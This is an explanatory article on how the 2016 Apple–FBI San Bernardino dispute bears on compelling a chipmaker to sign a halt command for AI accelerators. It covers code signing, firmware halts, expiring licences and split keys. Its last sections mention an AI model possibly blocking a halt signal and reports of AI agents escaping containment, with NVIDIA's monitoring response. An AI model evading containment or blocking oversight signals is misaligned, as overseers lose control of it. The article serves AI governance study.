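# The 2016 Apple–FBI dispute as a precedent for ordering a chipmaker to sign an AI halt command

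## What happened between Apple and the FBI in 2016, and what did it settle?

AI models train and run on specialised chips called AI accelerators. A manufacturer can build these chips to obey only commands that carry its digital signature, which nobody can produce without a secret number the manufacturer holds. If only a signed command could stop the chips in an emergency, could a government compel the manufacturer to sign one?

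In March 2016, a US court came within a day of hearing argument on a similar question. The FBI wanted Apple to write and sign software that would help it get into an iPhone used by a dead gunman. Apple refused, and the two sides fought over it for six weeks, until the FBI found another way into the phone.

### The phone and the order

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people and, by prosecutors' count, wounded another 22 at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino, California. Both attackers died in a shoot-out with police later that day. A post that morning on a Facebook page associated with Malik had pledged allegiance to the leader of Islamic State. The FBI wanted to know whether anyone else had taken part in the attack.

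The next day agents with a search warrant found an iPhone 5C in a black Lexus that Farook had used. The phone belonged to his employer, the San Bernardino County Department of Public Health, which consented to the search. Agents could not read it because they did not know the passcode. Ten wrong guesses might make the phone destroy the keys to its data, and the software imposed waits between guesses, up to an hour after the ninth.

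The FBI had older copies of some of the data, from backups on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The last was made on 19 October 2015, about six weeks before the attack. The phone might have backed itself up again, but the county had made that impossible by remotely resetting the iCloud password in the hours after the shooting, hoping to get at the data. Prosecutors disclosed the reset in a footnote to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), and added that backups seemed to hold less than the phone itself.

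On 16 February 2016 the prosecutors asked a federal court to order Apple to assist. They relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders in aid of their jurisdiction. The application was *ex parte*, meaning the judge heard from them and not from Apple. "The assistance sought can only be provided by Apple," they wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016).

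Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, granted the application the same day. Magistrate judges handle warrants and other preliminary matters in federal trial courts. Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI guess the passcode by machine, and the method she set out was special iPhone software, signed by Apple, that would run only on this phone. The three-page *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* is the prosecutors' proposed text with Pym's signature at the end, and it contains no discussion of the law. Apple had five business days to ask for relief if it thought the burden unreasonable.

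In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), dated the day of the order, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the software a backdoor and "too dangerous to create". He argued that once the technique existed, it would work on any number of phones. Under the heading "A Dangerous Precedent", he also objected to the use of the All Writs Act, arguing that if a court could order this under the Act, the government could go on to demand software that intercepted messages or switched on a phone's microphone.

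### Six weeks of filings

On 19 February, before the five days had run out, the Justice Department asked Pym to compel Apple to comply, on the ground that Cook's letter had made the company's intentions clear. Prosecutors attributed Apple's refusal to concern for its business model and brand. They pointed out that Apple had for years obeyed All Writs Act orders to extract data from iPhones running older software. They argued that this order concerned one phone and that the new software need never leave Apple's possession.

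The same day, Pym's *Scheduling Order* (2016) lifted the five-day deadline, gave Apple until 26 February to respond and set a hearing for 22 March.

Apple filed a motion to vacate on 25 February, asking Pym to cancel her order. It argued that the All Writs Act gave no basis "to conscript Apple" into writing such software, and that the order would violate the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, according to the case summary in *Apple v. FBI* by EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting Apple. Apple also said it would need new code, detailed documentation and rigorous testing, and would have to staff a "hacking" department full time if more demands followed, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). On 1 March Apple filed its *Notice of Objections to February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), citing the procedural rules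 that let a party take a magistrate judge's order to a higher-ranking district judge.

Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that backed Apple. Associations of police chiefs, sheriffs and prosecutors backed the government, as did families of some of the victims. The chipmaker Intel also wanted to file in support of Apple, but Pym denied it permission on 7 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

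By the last round of briefs, the two sides disagreed about what the case was about. On 10 March the prosecutors called the order "modest" and said it concerned a "single iPhone". Apple (2016) replied on 15 March that the government wanted a court to impose what Congress had so far declined to require. It quoted the FBI's director, James Comey, who had told a congressional committee two weeks earlier that the question went far beyond any one case and that "the courts cannot resolve that".

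Pym never heard the argument, because on 21 March prosecutors asked her to cancel the next day's hearing. They explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Ex Parte Application for a Continuance* (2016) that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone on Sunday 20 March, and that the FBI needed time to test it.

Pym held a conference call that afternoon. Theodore Boutrous, for Apple, asked her to cancel the order, since it rested on the claim that only Apple could help. Tracy Wilkison, for the government, thought that was premature because the method might fail. Pym cancelled the hearing and suspended the order. She said she was inclined to go ahead if the method failed, since both sides had already fully briefed the matter.

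On the same call, Boutrous complained that the government had portrayed Apple as flouting a court order. Pym disagreed with that portrayal. She said the order had effectively been on hold throughout the briefing and was not at a stage where anyone could enforce it, according to the court's *Reporter's Transcript of Oral Proceedings* (2016). Apple used the time the judge had given it to object, so 2016 is not an example of a company defying a court and getting away with it.

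A week later, on 28 March, prosecutors wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Status Report* (2016) that the government "has now successfully accessed the data", and they asked Pym to vacate her order. She did so on 29 March, 42 days after signing it. In the court's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), she also denied both sides' motions as moot because no live dispute remained for her to decide. Eileen Decker, the US attorney in charge, said the government had ended the case "solely" because a third party had helped it unlock the phone, as DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016) reported. Apple said in a statement carried by Courthouse News that the case "should never have been brought".

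### Who opened the phone, and whether the FBI could have asked sooner

Comey confirmed that the FBI had bought the tool but would not name the seller. He later indicated that it cost more than $1.3 million. The FBI did not get the rights to the technical details, and Comey said the tool worked only on the iPhone 5C and older models. Some news outlets at first identified the seller as Cellebrite, an Israeli company. In 2021 The Washington Post reported that it was Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, and credited the researchers Mark Dowd and David Wang with the work.

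On the phone, the FBI found only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

The dispute also raised the question of whether the FBI had needed Apple's help at all. Amy Hess, the senior FBI official responsible for technology, came to suspect that some of her staff had kept quiet about what they could do while she and Comey told Congress that the FBI could not get into the phone without Apple. She had regarded the phone as the "poster child" for the FBI's wider complaint about encryption, and she feared that one unit chief had wanted a court victory over Apple more than he wanted the data. Her concerns reached the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, which published its findings in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018).

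The inspector general cleared the FBI of lying, because nobody there had a working method to unlock the phone when Comey testified on 9 February and 1 March, or when prosecutors first went to court. But the FBI had not searched thoroughly for one. The unit in charge of the phone, which mostly handled evidence in criminal cases, left the search to a senior engineer, who asked around informally and kept no record of whom he asked. The unit sought only methods its partners already had, and did not ask them to check with their outside vendors.

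A second unit, which did classified hacking work, had such vendors. Its chief told the inspector general that he had stayed out because he understood there was a "line in the sand" against using national security tools in criminal cases. After a colleague appealed for "any kind of solution" at a managers' meeting on 11 February, he changed his mind and began calling vendors on his own initiative. He knew that one vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a method for this model and operating system but had set the work aside, and he asked it to finish. Five days after the meeting, prosecutors told Pym that only Apple could help.

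The vendor came forward on 16 March, one day after Apple's final brief. When the chief of the first unit found out who had brought the vendor in, he was annoyed and asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?"

After reading a draft, the FBI disputed part of this, telling the inspector general that the vendor had developed the method on its own and that there had been no delay. The inspector general was not persuaded, because the second unit's chief said unequivocally that he had asked for the work and two other officials gave consistent testimony. The disagreement affects how much blame the FBI deserves. But on either account Apple was not the only route, because a contractor the FBI already worked with had made substantial progress on another.

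Courts consider whether an outsider's help is necessary before ordering it, so a government that wanted a chipmaker's signature would probably have to claim that it needed it. In the San Bernardino case, prosecutors claimed in good faith that they needed Apple's help, but that claim held for less than five weeks.

### What the order is worth as precedent

A precedent is an earlier ruling that a court uses to decide a later case. A binding precedent comes from a higher court, and a judge must follow it even if she thinks it is wrong. The Supreme Court binds every federal court, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit binds the federal trial courts of California and its neighbours. Any other ruling is at most persuasive, meaning that a judge may adopt its reasoning if she finds it convincing but does not have to.

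During the San Bernardino case, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, was considering whether to order Apple to unlock a different iPhone. The California prosecutors noted in their February motion that nothing he decided would bind Pym. Ten days later Orenstein (2016) ruled against the government, and Apple's lawyers quoted his opinion in their March reply. Pym did not have to follow the ruling, but Apple was entitled to try to persuade her with Orenstein's reasoning.

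Pym's order could not have bound other courts, because it was a trial-level ruling. A binding answer would have required an appeal to the Ninth Circuit and a written decision there. Vacating the order ended its force between the parties. A judge today would find no reasoning in the order to follow, and Pym had heard only one side when she signed it. The earlier orders that Apple obeyed without complaint are weak support for a similar reason. They show what courts and companies were used to doing, but nobody had argued against them.

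No US court appears to have decided since then, after full argument, whether a judge can order an unwilling company to write and sign software. Orenstein's ruling comes closest, but it concerned an older system from which Apple could already extract data. The government appealed, then dropped the case in April 2016 after someone supplied the passcode, so no higher court ruled in that case either. Warrant cases often begin under seal, as this one did, so a sealed ruling could exist without public notice. On the public record, the order Pym signed would help neither side in a dispute over a halt order, but the chipmaker could cite Orenstein's ruling and the government could answer that it isn't binding precedent.

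## Why did the FBI need Apple's signature?

The FBI had Farook's phone, a warrant to search it and software that could guess iPhone passcodes. It could not run that software on the phone because of a practice called code signing. An iPhone starts up only with software that carries Apple's digital signature, and only Apple could produce that signature.

### How a device recognises its maker's software

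A digital signature starts with a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash. But anyone can calculate a hash, so it doesn't prove who made the file.

To sign a file, the maker needs a pair of keys, which are two mathematically related numbers. It keeps the private key, or signing key, secret and builds the public key into its devices. The maker combines the file's hash with the signing key to produce a signature, which it attaches to the file. The device uses the public key to recover the hash from the signature, then compares it with the hash it calculates from the file. If the two match, the file came from someone who holds the signing key, and nobody has altered it since.

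An example with small numbers shows how this works in RSA, a widely used signature scheme. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the signing key is 7, and a program's hash is 4. The maker raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33, and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The device raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash, so the program runs.

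If someone alters the program so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. The altered program needs the signature 14, which the signer calculates with the secret 7. In this example anyone could work out the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 times 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and no publicly known method can factor those in a practical time on existing computers.

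An iPhone checks for Apple's signature at each stage as it starts up. The first code to run is the boot ROM, which contains Apple's public key. Apple builds this code into the processor during manufacture, and no later software can change it. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the boot ROM on older phones such as the 5C checks the signature on a small program called the Low-Level Bootloader before running it. That program checks the next one, iBoot, which checks the kernel, the core of the operating system.

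Apple calls this sequence the chain of trust. If an attacker replaces the kernel, iBoot's check fails, and if the attacker replaces iBoot, the check before it fails. The attacker cannot replace the boot ROM, because it is part of the chip. A phone that fails these early checks enters a mode that lets its owner reinstall the software over a cable, but that software also needs Apple's signature.

Prosecutors accused Apple of designing its phones to defeat warrants. Code signing also has the ordinary purpose of keeping criminals' software off people's devices. Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander made this point in a declaration that Apple filed with the *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (2016). He noted that the US government's standards institute had endorsed the underlying technique for mobile devices, and that the carmaker Tesla signs its software updates.

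### A program that the phone would not run

Stacey Perino, an engineer who led the FBI's work on extracting data from devices, told the court in *Declaration of Stacey Perino* (2016) that software for guessing iPhone passcodes had existed for years. The iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 had a bug in the boot ROM that let anyone load unsigned code. Researchers published the bug, and both the FBI and Cellebrite built tools that used it to start a locked phone with their own software and try every passcode.

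Apple fixed the bug in the iPhone 4S in 2011. After that, the FBI could test its guessing software only on "jailbroken" devices, on which someone has used a flaw to switch off the signature checks. It ran a publicly available program, with minor code changes, on a jailbroken iPhone 6 Plus and recovered the passcode. The program also worked on a jailbroken iPad Air 2 with newer software, but it triggered the waits between guesses and would probably have erased the device.

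None of this helped with Farook's phone, which agents had found switched off. Perino knew of no published jailbreak for an iPhone 5C that worked before someone had entered the passcode at least once after switching it on. To run their passcode-guessing program without Apple, the agents would therefore have needed the passcode first.

The FBI also could not copy the encrypted data to a faster computer and guess the passcode there. The key to the data depends on both the passcode and the UID, a 256-bit number fused into each phone's processor. Software cannot read the UID directly, Apple keeps no record of it, and it has far too many possible values to try. Neuenschwander thought it was possible to discover a phone's UID, but the FBI did not claim to have a way to do so. The FBI therefore had to guess the passcode on the phone itself, using software the phone would run.

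The FBI may have lacked more than the signature. Perino conceded that the existing program would need further development, including changes to the kernel, to avoid the waits and the risk of erasure. Prosecutors wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that the FBI could not modify the phone's software without both Apple's signature and its source code, the human-readable version of its programs. Neuenschwander, however, took Perino's examples as proof that the FBI and its partners could develop this kind of code themselves. Either way, a finished program would have needed Apple's signature.

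Apple's signature is necessary only while the iPhone's signature checks can't be bypassed. The boot ROM bug had made it unnecessary on older iPhones, and a tool opened Farook's phone in March 2016 without Apple's help.

### What GovtOS had to do

Apple called the special software GovtOS. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California required it to run from the phone's temporary memory, leave the installed operating system and Farook's data unchanged, and perform three functions.

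First, it had to bypass or disable the automatic erase function, whether or not Farook had switched it on. Nobody could tell from the outside whether the function was on. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the county said it was on when Farook received the phone, and the last iCloud backup also showed it turned on.

Second, GovtOS had to let the FBI send passcode guesses electronically, by cable or wirelessly, instead of typing them on the screen. Third, it had to remove any delay that Apple's software deliberately added between guesses, beyond the time the hardware itself needed.

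The hardware does need some time, because the phone has to combine each guess with the UID in a deliberately slow calculation. The usual figure for this is about 80 milliseconds. Farook's phone asked for four digits, so there were 10,000 possible codes:

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Trying all one million six-digit codes would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. On average, the right code would turn up halfway through a full search. Perino gave the court a more cautious estimate for the four-digit code, "less than a day", depending on how Apple set up the software.

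Of the three functions, disabling automatic erasure mattered most, because with erasure on, the FBI could safely make only nine guesses. With erasure off but an hour's wait after each guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take almost 14 months. Typing by hand was a smaller obstacle. At five seconds a guess, agents working in shifts could try all the four-digit codes in about 14 hours, though a six-digit code could take them 58 days.

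GovtOS would have removed the obstacles to guessing the phone's passcode without breaking its encryption, so it would have worked well only against short codes. If Farook had chosen six random characters from the lower-case letters and digits, trying all of the roughly 2.2 billion possibilities would have taken about five and a half years.

### One phone or all phones?

Cook had told customers that the software could work on any number of phones, and prosecutors replied that it would work on only one. Both sides relied on the way Apple ties a signature to a particular device.

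Every iPhone has an identification number called the ECID, which Apple builds into the processor. Unlike the UID, it is not secret. When a phone installs a new version of its operating system, it sends Apple's server its ECID, the hashes of the software it is about to install and a random number it will use only once. The server signs all of these together and sends back the signature. The phone then checks that the signature is valid, that the ECID is its own and that the random number is the one it just sent. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old approval to reinstall outdated software.

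If someone takes software that Apple signed for one phone and changes the ECID to match another, the signature becomes invalid, just as it did when the hash changed from 4 to 5 in the example above. Perino concluded that GovtOS, signed with the ECID of Farook's phone, would not run on any other iPhone. As a second safeguard, he suggested that Apple write the ECID into GovtOS itself and have the program shut down on any other phone.

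The U.S. Department of Justice based its security argument on the signed software, GovtOS, working only on Farook's phone, which the FBI held. A thief who stole the software from Apple could not use it on any other phone. Prosecutors added that Apple already protected its source code and signing key, which they called "the keys to the kingdom," and so could protect GovtOS as well. The order also allowed Apple to keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely.

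Neuenschwander replied that Perino had misdescribed how Apple makes software. Apple builds one operating system for each model, rather than one for each of its hundreds of millions of devices, and each device gets its own signature at installation. He wrote that once GovtOS existed, Apple could probably adapt it for another phone of the same model within minutes, and so could an attacker with "sufficient access".

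Perino was right that the signed file would work on only one phone, however many people copied it, but Neuenschwander was also right that Apple could sign the underlying program again for another iPhone 5C with very little work.

The danger depends on what "sufficient access" means. A thief with only the program would still need Apple's systems to sign it for a second phone, and anyone who could get that signature could already have had other harmful software signed. GovtOS would have saved such a person from having to write a passcode-guessing program. That is a real risk, especially if Apple had to keep the program ready and staff had to use it often, but it is smaller than the risk of a master key. Neuenschwander also worried that criminals might threaten the employees who built it.

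Apple uses a comparable restriction for the special iPhones it provides to security researchers. These phones run software that permits things an ordinary iPhone does not. According to Apple, the researchers' version of iBoot checks for a physical marker in the chip and will not start on a customer's phone. A maker can therefore confine permissive software to particular hardware, at least while it still controls what it signs.

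Neuenschwander's point is stronger when applied to later court orders. If Apple had written the program for the FBI, it could no longer have objected to an order for another locked iPhone 5C by saying it would have to create something new. The remaining work would have taken minutes. Each signed copy would have worked on only one phone, but Apple could have signed a copy for another, and the courts would have decided whether it had to.

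GovtOS would not have worked on every iPhone. Neuenschwander's claim covered phones of the same model. On newer ones, such as the iPhone 6, Apple had moved the passcode delays and the erase function into a separate security processor, so GovtOS would have needed substantial changes.

### Writing, signing and surrendering the key

A court could separately order Apple to write the software, to sign it, or to surrender the signing key so that someone else could sign. People who said that the court was compelling Apple to "unlock" a phone, or to "help", did not distinguish between these acts. Pym's order covered writing and signing the software but not surrendering the key, although prosecutors hinted in a footnote that they might accept the key instead.

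Writing GovtOS would have taken skilled work, which Apple estimated would occupy a small team for some weeks. The result would have been a new program that its maker could use again. But the company that signs a program does not have to write it. The FBI could have written the guessing software, or hired someone to write it, and asked Apple only for a signature.

Apple can sign software quickly and without revealing its signing key, as it does with every public version of its operating system. But the phone treats a valid signature as proof that Apple has authorised the software, so signing unfamiliar code is risky. When Perino pointed to existing tools that Apple might start from, Neuenschwander answered that using them would save no time, because Apple would first have to inspect the code, make sure it was not malicious, adapt it and test it. He had an interest in making the job sound hard,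 but a careful company would want to check a stranger's program before signing it, and the check could take far longer than the signing.

Surrendering the key goes much further than signing one program, because whoever has the key can sign any program for every device that trusts it, without asking the company again. A phone cannot detect whether Apple or someone else used the key, or whether Apple signed willingly. Apple's guidance for developers, which Perino quoted, treats a signing identity as "completely compromised" once it leaves the physical control of the people authorised to use it. Apple could not easily repair the damage, because the public key that starts the chain of trust is in the boot ROM, and Apple could not replace it on phones it had already sold.

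The FBI needed Apple's signature because Apple alone controlled the key. Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* describes an alternative called witness cosigning, in which independent parties sign software alongside its maker to protect users from secretly altered versions. Cosigning would have made less difference in the San Bernardino case, where the order was public from the first day and the dispute was over whether Apple had to obey it.

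## What would a chipmaker have to sign to halt AI accelerators?

In 2016 the FBI had the iPhone and wanted to use Apple's software on it, but needed Apple to sign that software. A government that wanted to stop AI accelerators might get the chipmaker's signature but would still not have the chips if they were in other people's data centres. The owner of a working accelerator has little reason to load firmware that stops it. How much the signature could achieve therefore depends on what the chipmaker built into the chip before selling it.

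### What the chips already check

Data-centre accelerators start up in much the same way as an iPhone. In one version of NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used to train AI models, a separate security controller checks that the GPU's firmware is genuine before the GPU may start (NVIDIA product brief, quoted in Petrie, 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*).

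The controller also provides rollback protection. The chip stores the number of the oldest firmware version it will accept, and that number can only go up. Without this protection, an owner who disliked an update could reinstall the previous version, which also carries a valid signature. The brief also lists key revocation, which normally lets the maker retire a stolen signing key. Apple could not do that with the key in the iPhone's boot ROM.

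An H100 can also prove remotely what firmware it is running, a process called attestation. In attestation, the chip rather than its maker does the signing. The chip collects information about itself and signs it with its own private key, and the recipient checks the signature using a public key that the maker has on record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), drawing on work by the research institute RAND, describes the H100's version, which relies on keys that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU during manufacture. Intel and AMD offer comparable protections, but mainly in the general-purpose processors that sit beside the accelerators.

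Cloud companies use attestation reports to reassure customers who share machines. A regulator could use the same kind of report to check whether an owner had installed a particular update. But attestation cannot stop a chip, and an owner who does not want to send a report can disconnect it.

### What a maker can do to a chip it has sold

NVIDIA can sign new firmware for its chips, but it says its GPUs have "no kill switch" and no feature that lets NVIDIA or any other remote party disable them. The statement, which Mujtaba reported for the technology site Wccftech, was about new monitoring software that customers can choose to install to track their own GPUs. Outsiders have limited ways to check such a denial because chipmakers publish little about their security features.

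The owner normally decides whether to install new firmware. Petrie, who wanted to add restrictions to chips already in use, suggested that governments compel owners to update them if the law allowed it. Otherwise, governments could give owners who updated easier access to future chips, and the maker could make the update a condition of the warranty. Those measures might work over months but would be of little use in an emergency.

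A chip with no network connection would receive a command or an update only if someone delivered it by hand. The owner of an isolated data centre could do that with a portable drive, but a thief or smuggler would not. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

### Writing new firmware

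If NVIDIA's account is right, an order to halt its existing chips could only require a halt through new firmware. NVIDIA's engineers would write and test firmware that starts the chip but does not run computations, and give it a higher version number than any release in use. NVIDIA would then sign it and send it to the owners. Each owner would have to install it, restart the chips and raise the rollback limit so that nobody could restore the old version. Attestation reports could then confirm the result. To make the chips usable again, NVIDIA would have to sign another release.

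The engineering might take longer than the few weeks Apple estimated for GovtOS. Petrie estimated three months for a first version of firmware that enforces licences, and six months for a robust one. Firmware that only halts the chip should be simpler, because it does not have to measure work or check licences. Petrie also noted that NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021, a harder task because the restriction had to distinguish one kind of work from another.

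But such firmware would not stop an owner who refused to install it. An owner willing to install it could simply turn off the power, so the firmware would help mainly afterwards, by making the chips difficult for anyone to restart.

NVIDIA's signed halt firmware would also be dangerous to have in circulation. Apple could have limited GovtOS to one phone, but firmware meant to halt every chip of a given model would run on all of them. An intruder who gained control of a data centre's computers could then use it to disable the chips there. If NVIDIA knew which chips it had to stop, it could reduce that risk by listing their identification numbers in the firmware, as Perino suggested for GovtOS.

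### Signing a command the chip already understands

With a built-in halt, the owner would not have to install anything. Before selling the chip, the maker would add a stop function and a public key for checking commands. In an emergency, the maker would sign a short message listing the identification numbers of the chips to stop, along with a number that prevents anyone from reusing the message. Someone would send the message over the network, and each chip would check the signature and stop.

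The chipmaker would not have to write new software and could sign the command within minutes, so it could not object that the order demanded months of work. The command would still have to reach the chips through the data centre's network, which the owner controls. If the emergency involved an AI model acting against its operators' wishes, the model might also have access to the computer that relays the command.

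In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton assume that an AI system or a hostile person may try to block the signal, and they would place the controls in circuits that software cannot reach. They would also slow a chip instead of stopping it, because a complete shutdown interrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure.

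Researchers tested the idea on a simulation of NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU. To answer a question, a language model first processes the prompt and then generates the reply one piece at a time. Reducing one of the chip's memory caches to an eighth of its capacity cut performance on prompt processing by up to 80 percent. Making that cache respond eight times more slowly cut performance on reply generation by about the same amount. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, which is well under a thousandth of a second.

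These results suggest that the circuits would be fast and cheap, although nobody has yet built them into a GPU. The researchers left open who should have the power to send the signal, but they specified that the chip must check it cryptographically, so someone would have to hold a signing key.

### Letting a licence run out

A chip with an expiring licence runs only while the licence is valid, so nobody has to deliver anything to stop it in an emergency. Researchers call this offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licences to temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of computing.

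In Petrie's 2024 design, a licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identification number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is meant for it, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the serial number and runs normally while a meter counts down the allowance. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner supplies another licence.

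His sample licence allows a million billion cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU, it would last about a week:

1,000,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,500,000,000 ≈ 667,000 seconds, or just under 8 days

To halt the chips, the signer only has to stop issuing licences. This also works on offline chips, whose owner can email their identification numbers and carry the licences back on a drive. Stolen chips stop when their last licence runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the arrangement as a pause button that governments could use after the chips have left the factory.

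The halt would be slow, because every chip would keep running until it used up its allowance. Owners might also have saved up spare licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue new ones only after attestation shows the owner has used the old ones. Shorter licences would make the halt quicker, but they would leave every law-abiding customer more dependent on a steady supply. In his later paper, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate work.

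Existing chips may impose a longer delay because they have limited secure memory for recording used licences, perhaps tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip had 100 bits and each licence used one, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year working life. A chip could avoid this limit by generating a new random number for every request, much as an iPhone does when it installs software.

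With expiring licences, the government's demand would be the reverse of the one in 2016. Prosecutors then wanted Apple to produce a signature it had never produced before. A chipmaker that issued such licences would already be signing them every week, and the government would ask it to stop. If it obeyed, a customer whose chips had stopped working might ask a court to make it resume signing.

That assumes the maker issues the licences. Petrie would rather have a regulator issue them, because a maker might hesitate to refuse its own customers. A government with its own licensing key would not need the chipmaker's cooperation in an emergency. It would need that cooperation beforehand, because in Petrie's design the chip finds the regulator's public key in its firmware, which the maker has to sign.

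### How much of this exists

Petrie thought chipmakers could add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year. The H100 appeared to have the necessary security features, although he could not tell how much secure memory was free. Owners would still have to install the update, but they would do so before any emergency. The main weakness is that someone with the right equipment might physically disable the meter or the part that halts the chip.

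His 2025 design addresses that weakness by spreading the check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits would each verify licences and control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent.

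A different proposal, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator. This processor would monitor everything that entered or left the accelerator and could enforce licences. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor could permanently disable the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version would work but expect strong physical security to take several years.

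The closest commercial parallel is Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor the customer has already bought. RAND's researchers cited it as a precedent for their licensing scheme, in which an unlicensed GPU would run at 1 percent of its normal performance. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms lists hardware off-switches among those that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

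Deployment would take longer still. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 think-tank report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, a programme begun at the end of 2026 would reach most chips between 2032 and 2034. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside such a system.

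### Dividing the key

Each of these designs could give one organisation the power to stop a large share of the world's AI computing. A split key would spread that power, because the maker would build chips that accept a command or licence only if enough approved parties have signed it. Each party would review the request and decide whether to sign. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from, for example, two-thirds of a group of regulators.

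The effect of requiring several signatures depends on whether they stop the chips or keep them running. Suppose four of six regulators must sign. With a built-in halt, four would have to agree to stop the chips. With an expiring licence, any three could stop them by refusing to sign, because the other three would be too few to renew it. If all six had to sign, any one regulator could block a built-in halt, or stop the chips under an expiring licence by refusing to renew it.

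A regulator that was slow to answer would have the same effect as one that refused. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory as an open problem for proposals to put large training runs under joint control. He rates them as speculative and notes that nobody has built a prototype. If the chipmaker held one of several necessary keys, a court with power only over the chipmaker could not produce a halt command.

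### NVIDIA's case against a kill switch

In August 2025, NVIDIA wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems depend on its GPUs. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

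NVIDIA's example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Clipper encrypted communications, but the government kept a store of keys that gave it access to them. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and NVIDIA argues that the mere existence of government access reduced people's confidence in it.

The comparison holds only in part, because Clipper would have let officials read private messages, while a halt command would let someone stop a machine without revealing what was on it. Both rely on a central secret whose theft would affect every device. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the licensing key could run any number of chips, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would disable them all permanently. He proposes backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a split key, which would reduce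 these risks but not eliminate them.

NVIDIA already has to guard its firmware signing key, because a thief could use it to sign software that disabled the company's GPUs, although the thief would still need a way to install that software. A built-in halt would make such a theft more dangerous, because the thief could then use a stolen key to stop chips without installing anything.

Before NVIDIA's statement, Castro (2024) had objected on other grounds in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, arguing that on-chip controls would make American chips more expensive and leave foreign buyers worried that the US government could shut down their computers on its own. Splitting the key with foreign holders would ease some of that worry, though the US government might be reluctant to share the power.

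Some supporters of on-chip safeguards reply that they are asking for much less. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that backers of the Chip Security Act stress that it covers only data-centre GPUs. The bill's draft avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. That is a good defence of the bill, but it doesn't answer NVIDIA's argument about kill switches. Petrie, who does want an off-switch, has to rely on his engineering precautions to answer it.

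### A safeguard that the customer controls

In September 2026, NVIDIA introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform in response to reports from several AI laboratories that AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, had escaped from the environments meant to contain them. The platform's two main parts are OpenShell, which runs each agent in a restricted software environment, and Sentry, which monitors the agent from separate hardware (NVIDIA, 2026).

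Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a processor that handles network traffic and sits on the agent's only path to the AI model. According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry inspects traffic between the agent and the model and enforces rules about which models, tools and data the agent may use. It also examines the memory of the environment the agent runs in, so it does not rely on what the agent reports about its behaviour. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, even if someone has compromised the main computer.

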